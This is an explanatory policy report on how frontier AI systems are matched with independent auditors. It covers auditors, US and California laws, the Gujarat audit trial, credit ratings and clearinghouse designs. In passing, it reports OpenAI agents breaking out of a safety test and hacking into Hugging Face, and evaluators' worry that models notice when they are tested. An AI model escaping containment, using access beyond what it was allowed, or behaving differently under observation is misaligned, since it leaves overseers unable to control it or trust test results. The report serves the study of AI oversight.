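# Mechanisms for matching frontier AI systems with independent external auditors

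## How frontier AI systems get their auditors today

An external audit of a frontier AI system is an examination of that system, or of the safety practices around it, by an organisation (the auditor) outside the company that built it (the developer). A frontier AI system is one of the most capable models of the day, together with its safeguards and the way the developer deploys it. Auditors are also called evaluators, assessors and verifiers in laws and news reports.

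Developers test their own models before release, but the public has little means of checking the results they report. Much of the relevant information is confidential for good reason, such as security arrangements or test questions that lose their value once they leak, so publishing everything would not solve this. An external auditor can review this material in confidence and give a judgement that does not come from the developer. The value of that judgement depends partly on who the auditor is, and therefore on who chose the auditor, which at present is usually the developer.

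Much of the work consists of evaluations, in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for example, and others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. An auditor may also examine the company's safety protocols instead of the model. The results can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release, but they are weaker evidence than the word "audit" suggests, for two reasons that a better way of choosing auditors would not change. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that results often reveal little about behaviour outside the settings of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly notice when someone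 is testing them.

### Who the auditors are

The best-known auditors are small research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates models and has investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Governments also run evaluation bodies, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Commercial auditors include EquiStamp, which builds and runs evaluations; the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients; and the consultancy Accenture, which entered the field in September 2026.

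Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has lobbied for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the AI auditing field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. This rough figure comes from an interested party and probably overstates the choice open to any one developer, because auditors specialise. SecureBio, for example, has expertise in biology and cannot replace a specialist in cyberattacks. Conflicts of interest narrow the choice further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise will mostly have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

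Funding also creates difficulties. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing power it uses, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Commercial auditors charge their clients. The work can be expensive. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require his firm to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators out of a common pool. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has endorsed that idea,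 according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### How an engagement begins

An engagement usually starts when a developer with a model nearly ready for release chooses which outside organisations to approach. The developer signs a contract with them and decides what they may see and for how long. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access to private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach the usage caps.

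OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its model Astra before the public release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received four days, according to the disclosure that NPR cites. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, so their complaints call for some discount, but that interest does not easily explain the disclosed gap between four days and twenty.

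The same dependence may affect what auditors write. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR spoke of "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing. Neither remark proves that any particular report was too lenient, and the evidence on whether auditors are lenient toward companies that choose them comes mostly from older industries.

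Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important threshold, since a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, a developer needs its auditor in place months before launch.

### Why the choice became contentious in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a safety test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. Critics have also attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest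 in AI risk, and some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies. Defenders reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to the work. Both points seem correct, which makes such ties hard to avoid.

Anthropic went outside that community in mid-September, when it announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, the first arrangement of its kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was interested in something similar. But Accenture already has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large firms. NPR found that neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release. A large commercial firm may therefore have fewer friends among AI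 researchers but still have a lot to lose by displeasing the developer.

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and presented the White House accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA had signed. The companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, so the company that hires the auditor also judges whether that auditor is independent.

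In September, over 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their findings and whose conflicts of interest are disclosed. The letter also suggested that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation.

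### What the laws and bills provide

American legislators have mostly focused on who may call themselves an auditor. The table compares the two duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill, with two California laws of September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the text of the first law, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the official digest of the second. "Independent verification organization" (IVO) is the bills' term for an auditor that a government licenses or recognises.

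| | Who licenses | Who selects | Who pays | Which conflicts it bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | No one, though the auditor must have shown competence | The developer | The developer may pay, but not by result | A financial interest of either party in the other |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer, among licensed IVOs | No rule on fees | The Under Secretary writes the rules; IVOs must show independence from the AI industry |
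| SB 813 | California's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Whoever wants an assessment | The assessed party may pay market rates, but not by result | Dependence on the assessed party in operations or management, or control by it |
| AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | The client | Auditors pay a yearly registration fee; the digest has no rule on audit fees | Job talks with the client during the audit; any interest likely to impair objectivity |

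Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports it. The Act would require a yearly audit of developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The audit would check only whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework and the practices behind it are good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

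The bill would give the Under Secretary, a new official, 180 days to write regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest. Independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" is a broader test than independence from one client. A strict reading might exclude METR, which receives free computing power, and Accenture, which works with Anthropic, while a lenient reading would allow both. Section 5, which governs IVOs, also does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same one.

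The government would stay involved after licensing. An IVO would have to report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The Under Secretary could also revoke licences, or demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce earlier findings. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would allow this demand to go to the developer or to "a licensed IVO", without specifying that it must be the one the developer retained. On one reading, an official could therefore order a second opinion from an auditor the developer did not choose, which is the closest the bill comes to letting officials select auditors.

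Its drafters seem to have worried that there would be too few IVOs. A developer would have to retain one starting a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer grows large enough for the duty to apply, whichever is later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and the barriers to entry.

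California has gone further in one respect, since its two measures are law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026, so commentary from the summer that treats SB 813 as a failed bill is out of date. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and gives the Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The law is voluntary and expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO. An audit to a recognised standard gives a developer some help in court, because it is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

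AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting a covered audit in California. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the matter under audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The law covers audits of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon might well fall outside that definition. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and convened a group of experts to propose something stronger.

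That group's recommendations came out on 18 November in an 85-page report. They would make independent testing compulsory at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license auditors and could withdraw the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise. The report recommends only that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of companies hiring them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would apparently still pay, since the report also recommends a surcharge on the fees they pay auditors. None of this is law, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

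The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits and verification of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists three state frontier safety laws that the clause targets, which are California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois' SB 315. The future of any state rule on selecting auditors depends on whether Congress passes the clause.

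The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. The recommendation leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, is also voluntary.

### The assignment problem

Licensing determines who may audit, but in most of these schemes the developer still chooses from the list of licensed auditors.

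A system due for an audit and an auditor form an eligible pair if putting them together breaks no rule on competence, conflict of interest, access, rotation or capacity. A matching is a list of eligible pairs in which each system has the auditors it needs and no auditor has more systems than it can handle. With a few dozen auditors, many of them specialised and many with ties to developers, some systems may have only one or two eligible auditors, and a badly designed rule could leave a system with none.

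Matching developers with auditors well requires information that both sides would rather keep private. A developer knows when its next model will be ready and where its weak points are. An auditor knows how many staff it can spare, which of them have a spouse or former colleague at each company, and what its unpublished tests contain. The obvious solution is a broker, a central body that collects this information from both sides and decides who audits whom. California state officials would become brokers if the legislature adopted the experts' suggestion, and a private clearinghouse could do the same job.

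But such a broker would know every competing developer's release plans, and it could quietly send a friendly auditor to one company and a harsh one to another. Everyone would have to trust it, and it is hard to think of a candidate in the United States in 2026. White House officials suspect the established evaluators of being too close to the companies, and Newsom accuses the federal government of entrusting oversight to parties with a conflict of interest.

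An assignment "without a central trusted broker" is one in which no single body sees everyone's confidential information or can use its discretion to influence which auditor is assigned to which developer. Within those limits, an agency can license auditors, a legislature can set which conflicts of interest disqualify them, and somebody must still run the computers.

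## What happens when the audited company chooses its auditor

Taking the choice of auditor away from developers would require new rules and someone to administer them, which is worthwhile only if letting developers choose makes audits worse. The best evidence comes from older industries, mainly pollution control and credit ratings. One recent simulation of the AI evaluation market also provides evidence.

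### How choice leads to leniency

Most auditors want repeat business. If an auditor writes an unfavourable report, it may lose the client, and other companies may hear that it is strict, while a favourable report may attract companies that want the same treatment. These incentives can influence an auditor's reports even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the next contract.

The auditor also has reasons to be accurate, since a regulator may revoke its licence and its reputation may suffer. A rough formula helps to compare the two pressures. Let q be how much an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing business, and F the value of that business. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a falsely favourable report, and L what the auditor would then lose. Leniency pays when

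q × F > p × L

Assigning auditors nearly eliminates the risk that an auditor will lose a client over an unfavorable report, because the client cannot pick a replacement. Checking a sample of audits makes it more likely that a lax audit will be caught. Good fees give auditors more to lose if the regulator strikes them off. An assigned auditor could still take secret payments from the client, so assignment works better when someone also checks the audits.

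A company that chooses its auditor and only wants a favourable report also has no reason to pay for thorough work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines a market for pollution audits in which auditors who skipped the measurements could offer the lowest price. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl likewise expects licensed AI auditors to apply the government's minimum rules and compete for clients on speed and cost.

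The formula assumes that auditors weigh gains against losses deliberately, but they may not. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, even an assigned auditor could become lenient after many years with the same developer.

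In AI, F need not be a fee, and for METR it is access to models. There are also very few developers, so an auditor that upsets one loses a large part of its market. However, a developer may struggle to replace a rare specialist, which lowers q, although a developer with no legal duty to have an audit can go without.

There is little direct evidence from AI. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue's hiring software. They blame HireVue's control over publication for the conflicting accounts of the audit. This single case concerns how the findings were published more than how strict the testing was.

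### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in this study hired and paid its own private auditing firm. The rules already required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, and they barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

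The regulator thought the audit reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system as a control group and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four parts:

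- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Audit firms received plants in proportion to the number of certified teams they had.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
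- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the control plants, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what a second team measured at the same plants.

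| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | about 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

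The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors at the assigned plants still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at an assigned plant than at a plant that had hired it. So the improvement did not come from better firms joining the new system. The same licensed firms in Gujarat reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their readings, which matters for the American laws and bills because they concentrate on who may hold a licence.

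Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group about six months after the last audit visits. The drop came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those values. The pattern fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report had consequences, so AI audit schemes that attach no consequences to bad reports may not change developers' behaviour.

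The treatment plants received the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment, or any other single part, contributed. The figures in the table come from the last season of the second year, when accuracy pay was already in force. The trial does offer hints about the other parts. Treatment auditors reported higher pollution from the first season, before accuracy pay began, and their reported levels rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it started. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after a recent back-check of one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, and no comparable evidence exists for assignment alone.

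Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with back-checks, and assigning auditors achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements. The argument is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The researchers put the cost of the reform at roughly $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300, and call both figures tentative. They also warn that the effect could fade, for instance if back-checkers colluded with auditors. The regulator acted on the results. The trial's funder, 3ie, which pays for evaluations of development projects, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

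Gujarat had about as many auditors (42 firms in the first year and 34 in the second) as AI has today. Those firms shared hundreds of fairly similar plants, so no single client mattered much to them, but many were lenient anyway. AI auditors have fewer and larger clients, which probably makes the pressure to be lenient worse. The remedy of having a second auditor repeat the measurements is also harder to copy in AI. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit, but a second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards and access, and most dangerous capabilities have no agreed limit to compare with.

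### Credit ratings and the assignment rule of 2010

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The agencies held government licences, much as AI auditors would under the new bills. According to Scholl, if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies had little reason to resist, because any penalty for giving in would come years later and would not threaten their survival, while a strict agency would lose business immediately.

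Bad forecasts can also produce wrong grades, so the losses of 2008 do not prove leniency by themselves. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence. Strobl and Xia compared grades for the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The grades differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Both studies are observational, but they fit the theory that future fees affect judgement.

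In May 2010 the Senate passed a financial reform bill with a provision known as the Franken amendment. Under it, a board would have assigned an agency to give each of these securities its initial rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced the amendment with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The law still requires more than a study, although people often describe the change as Congress dropping the idea. Under the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC "shall" follow the study by setting up a system that stops issuers from selecting the agency, and it must use the Senate's version unless it finds a better one. However, the SEC has to act only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and the law sets no deadline for the rule.

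SEC staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, five months late, and the Commission took no view on its findings. The law firm Orrick summarised the report as a comparison of three options: assigning rating agencies, amending an existing rule on conflicts of interest, or changing how agencies earn their money. The staff recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013. When the article on the Gujarat trial came out that year, the audited party still hired its auditor directly in every market its authors knew of.

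The staff did identify real weaknesses in the Senate's plan. Rating agencies might decline to take part, and the market might not change much even if most of them joined. Issuers could also buy ratings beyond the assigned one and so keep shopping for a good grade. AI audits would have almost the same problem. A developer assigned a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one and publicise that report instead, unless the law gave weight only to the assigned audit. The episode also suggests that legislators who want auditors to be assigned should not leave the decision to a regulator's discretion. California's expert group has asked the state only to consider assigning evaluations, which is looser still.

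### A simulation of a captured evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which six AI developers compete for customers and funding over 40 monthly rounds while an evaluator publishes their scores on standard tests. The developers, funders and regulator either follow fixed rules or are played by a language model.

In one experiment, the evaluator is a company that collects fees from the developers it scores. A developer can pay for several attempts at a test and keep the best result, which raises its score without improving the model. Developers that pay also get an early indication of how new tests weight different skills. If an attempt has an average score μ and random noise of size σ, the best of N attempts will score roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). This formula overestimates the gain for small N. With normally distributed noise,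 ten attempts gain about 1.5σ, while the formula gives 2.1σ. A real precedent is Meta's private testing of 27 variants of its models on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

In language-model mode, Dave and colleagues ran the market with and without the paid evaluator for two random seeds, which fix the simulation's chance events. With the evaluator, the gap between published scores and what customers received was wider for both seeds, by 0.011 and 0.008. These differences are small, since most of the developers' capabilities start between 0.25 and 0.55. The average share of their budgets that developers spent on safety fell by about one percentage point. The market became less concentrated in these runs but more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules, and neither effect is statistically established.

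Two seeds are far too few to support a policy. The researchers chose settings that would make the effect visible, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The bigger limitation for the question of who picks the auditor is that the simulated market has only one evaluator, so developers cannot threaten to leave it for another. That evaluator also never scores leniently. The experiment therefore omits the mechanism that operated in Gujarat and in credit ratings. It does illustrate that paying clients can get inflated results even from an evaluator that scores every attempt honestly.

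### The case for letting developers choose

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not pick their auditors, and prefers compulsory liability insurance. It also sets out the usual case for private auditors, which is that they are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition pushes them to keep their standards current. But an auditor can be private no matter who selects it, so a defence of developer choice needs more specific arguments.

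One objection to assigning auditors by lottery is that the auditor may not suit the system. A developer knows what its system can do and which specialists could test it properly, whereas a lottery might send a biology group to examine hacking skills. This is a good objection to drawing from the full list of auditors, but a weaker one to drawing from a shortlist of suitable ones. The evidence from Gujarat doesn't address this problem, because any certified firm there could take the same readings. A developer that knows its system's weak points could also use that knowledge to avoid the auditor most likely to find them.

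Experience with a client is also valuable. An auditor needs time to learn how a developer trains, tests and deploys its models, and replacing the auditor every year would mean repeating that work each time. Duflo and colleagues accept this for complex fields such as financial auditing, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. That keeps most of the benefit but leads to closer ties between auditor and client.

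Developers can also move fast when they choose their own auditors. An assigned auditor may be busy the week a model is ready, and a delayed release costs the developer money. But the present system gives auditors little time to work. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, even though OpenAI chose its own auditor. An assignment made months in advance would at least let the auditor plan.

The argument about competition is the hardest to settle. Scholl, who is critical of developer choice, points out that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to push auditors to improve the science of measuring AI safety. Whether competition has that effect depends on what the buyer wants. In Gujarat, it drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Even there, a companion study by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for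 accuracy could charge more, so a few plants must have valued accuracy. AI developers might too, if investors, business customers and courts can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, did eventually lose its reputation and its clients, but only after Enron had collapsed. With AI, the failure that exposes a lenient auditor might be the disaster that the audit was supposed to prevent.

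Assigned auditors can also compete on accuracy. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, they earned more for accurate reports, and their reports apparently improved. Doing the same in AI would require a way to measure an audit's accuracy. That looks feasible for dangerous capabilities, because a second team can show that the first missed something by getting the model to do what the first team reported it could not. It is much harder for behaviour such as deception, where two careful teams may get different answers from the same model.

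## What a central clearinghouse would do, and which of its tasks need trust

If developers should not choose their auditors, the simplest alternative is for a central body to choose. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed such a body in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. Their clearinghouse would be a federal institution, giving the government direct oversight of auditing firms. It would accredit firms that meet minimum standards and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the accredited auditors, including newcomers to the market.

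Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board accredits the auditors under government oversight. Their plan goes further, because a public company still picks its own auditor from the accredited firms. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, suggests changing that too, for example by letting a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurance company assign auditors. None of these would be a perfect broker for AI. A stock exchange earns fees from the companies it lists. An insurer has a good incentive to want thorough audits, because it loses money if an audit misses something, but only for the losses it has agreed to cover.

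Shared fees would make an auditor's income depend less on satisfying any one developer, but the auditor would then depend on the clearinghouse for work. The auditor's expected loss from giving a developer an unfavourable report, q × F in the earlier formula, would shrink, but a similar loss could arise from displeasing the officials who assign audits. An auditor who thinks the officials want a certain company to pass has a reason to pass it. Assigning audits by a fixed rule or a lottery removes this reason, because officials can no longer use the next assignment to reward or punish anyone.

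If fees are voluntary, a developer that expects a strict auditor may stay out of the scheme unless joining brings something valuable, such as the help in court that SB 813 offers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes another pooled fund, which an independent operator would run partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money.

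Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under federal supervision partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies and increase partisan influence over them. If they are right, a federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to that influence, mostly in the decisions it left to officials' discretion. "Neutral" assignment could mean that officials weigh each case, apply a points system or draw lots. A partisan appointee could do a lot of damage if officials weighed each case, but very little if they drew lots in public.

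### Assignment by the Defense Department

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a plan for a different central broker, the Department of Defense. The plan builds on Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary, classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the benchmarks and also makes the final decision on which models cross the threshold. The plan's objection is that no outside expert could catch a mistake.

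Under the plan, a developer would volunteer a model and the department would issue a task order to a federally funded research centre, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment and report, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

These centres get their money from government sponsors, and their contracts restrict outside work, so a developer cannot threaten their income. However, they would not be independent of the broker, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centre, pay it and receive its report. According to the plan itself, the centres "are not perfectly insulated".

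The plan also gives some idea of what central assignment would cost. It budgets $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each later year, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year initially. That is $0.7–3.3 million in running costs per evaluation. These figures are starting points for planners, and a firm figure would need a formal estimate from the department.

FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, is the model for this division of labour. Independent assessors write the security reports, and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. Dividing a broker's work among separate bodies this way reduces how much anyone has to trust each one and needs no cryptography.

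### Brokers that only negotiate

A broker can also be useful without choosing auditors. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (January 2025), Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggested that government AI safety institutes could negotiate with companies on behalf of outside evaluators, for example over access to models, when the risks would harm third parties, as catastrophic misuse would. They expected this to make evaluators less dependent on company contracts. It would also let public bodies see those contracts and check whether the evaluators were examining the right risks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration favoured a milder version in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024): federal support for independent auditors, which could include help in getting access to systems.

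This kind of broker would help with problems like SecureBio's four days with Astra. An institute that negotiates for all evaluators can insist on 20 business days without exposing any one of them to retaliation. But the developer could still decide whom to invite, so evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient.

Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on public bodies. Governments may cut these bodies' budgets, and an AI safety institute that everyone depends on could become a "single point of failure". In the long run, they would prefer that public bodies oversee a private market with diverse funding.

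### The six tasks of a broker

A clearinghouse that assigned auditors would have six tasks. These involve different secrets and opportunities for abuse, so the clearinghouse could be replaced for some tasks and kept for others.

| Task | What the broker learns | How it could abuse this | What could take its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the register of auditors and of systems due for audit | Auditors' staff, owners and finances; developers' release dates | Keep out critics, admit allies, leak a competitor's plans | Published criteria and a public log of decisions, but someone must judge competence |
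| Checking which pairs are eligible | Personal and financial ties, spare staff, sensitive features of a system | Strike out strict auditors on a pretext, overlook a friend's ties | Fixed rules and cryptographic proofs for clear cases, people for the rest |
| Collecting preferences or scores | Which auditors a developer fears and which developers an auditor avoids | Tell the other side, alter or lose an entry | Encrypted entries that no single computer can read, or a lottery that needs no preferences |
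| Computing the matching | Every entry, and the result each possible change would produce | Change an entry, repeat a draw until the result suits | A published procedure, public randomness and secure multiparty computation |
| Announcing the result | The result before anyone else | Warn a favourite early, suppress an unwelcome result | Automatic release at a fixed time |
| Enforcing the result | Refusals, disputes and contract terms | Excuse some participants and punish others | Deposits that a participant forfeits by missing a deadline, but an authority for access orders, penalties and licences |

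The cryptographic proofs in the table are zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. An auditor could prove that it received less than a tenth of its income from one developer while keeping its accounts secret. But the proof would not reveal a payment that the auditor had left out of the accounts, so somebody must have the power to inspect the books and punish a false declaration.

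### Tasks that a procedure can take over

Computing the matching is the easiest task to take away from a broker, because anyone who applies the same rules to the same entries gets the same matching and can check the broker's work. The entries are private, which complicates the check, but secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another.

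Random draws are also easy to take away, and leaving them with a broker is risky. Suppose five auditors are eligible for a system and one of them is lenient. An honest draw picks the lenient auditor with a probability of 1 in 5. A broker that draws in private can try again and announce whichever result it likes. With k draws, the probability that the lenient auditor comes up at least once is

1 − (4/5)^k

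The chance is about 49% with three draws and 89% with ten, and nobody could tell from the announcement how many draws were made. Public randomness closes this loophole, as long as everyone knows in advance which random number will count.

The same broker could tamper with the list of eligible auditors instead of the draw. Removing three of the four strict auditors on technical grounds would raise the lenient auditor's chance from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2. Removing all four would make the lenient auditor certain to be chosen. Where a system has only one or two eligible auditors to begin with, deciding who is eligible practically decides the assignment. A fair lottery therefore achieves little if officials can freely decide who enters it.

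The preferences that participants submit can reveal sensitive information about them. A developer that ranks a particular biology auditor last, for example, may be worried about what that auditor would find. The preferences can be kept private by splitting the data among computers that belong to organisations with opposing interests, such as a developer, an evaluator and a university. Participants would then have to trust that the three will not all collude, which is easier than trusting any one of them.

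The broker needs little more than a fixed time and a public log to announce the result. Keeping it secret makes people suspicious even if the broker is honest. After Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary model testing, Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (August 2026) pointed out that outsiders would not know who the evaluators were or whether they were competent, and could suspect that a company had passed because of cronyism. The article recommends keeping secret only the details that could help an attacker. Those details will rarely include an assigned auditor's name.

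### Tasks that need an authority

No procedure can compute whether a biology laboratory is competent to test an AI model. Existing auditors could vote on newcomers, but they would be judging their own competitors. Officials have biases too. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that warns about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new ones.

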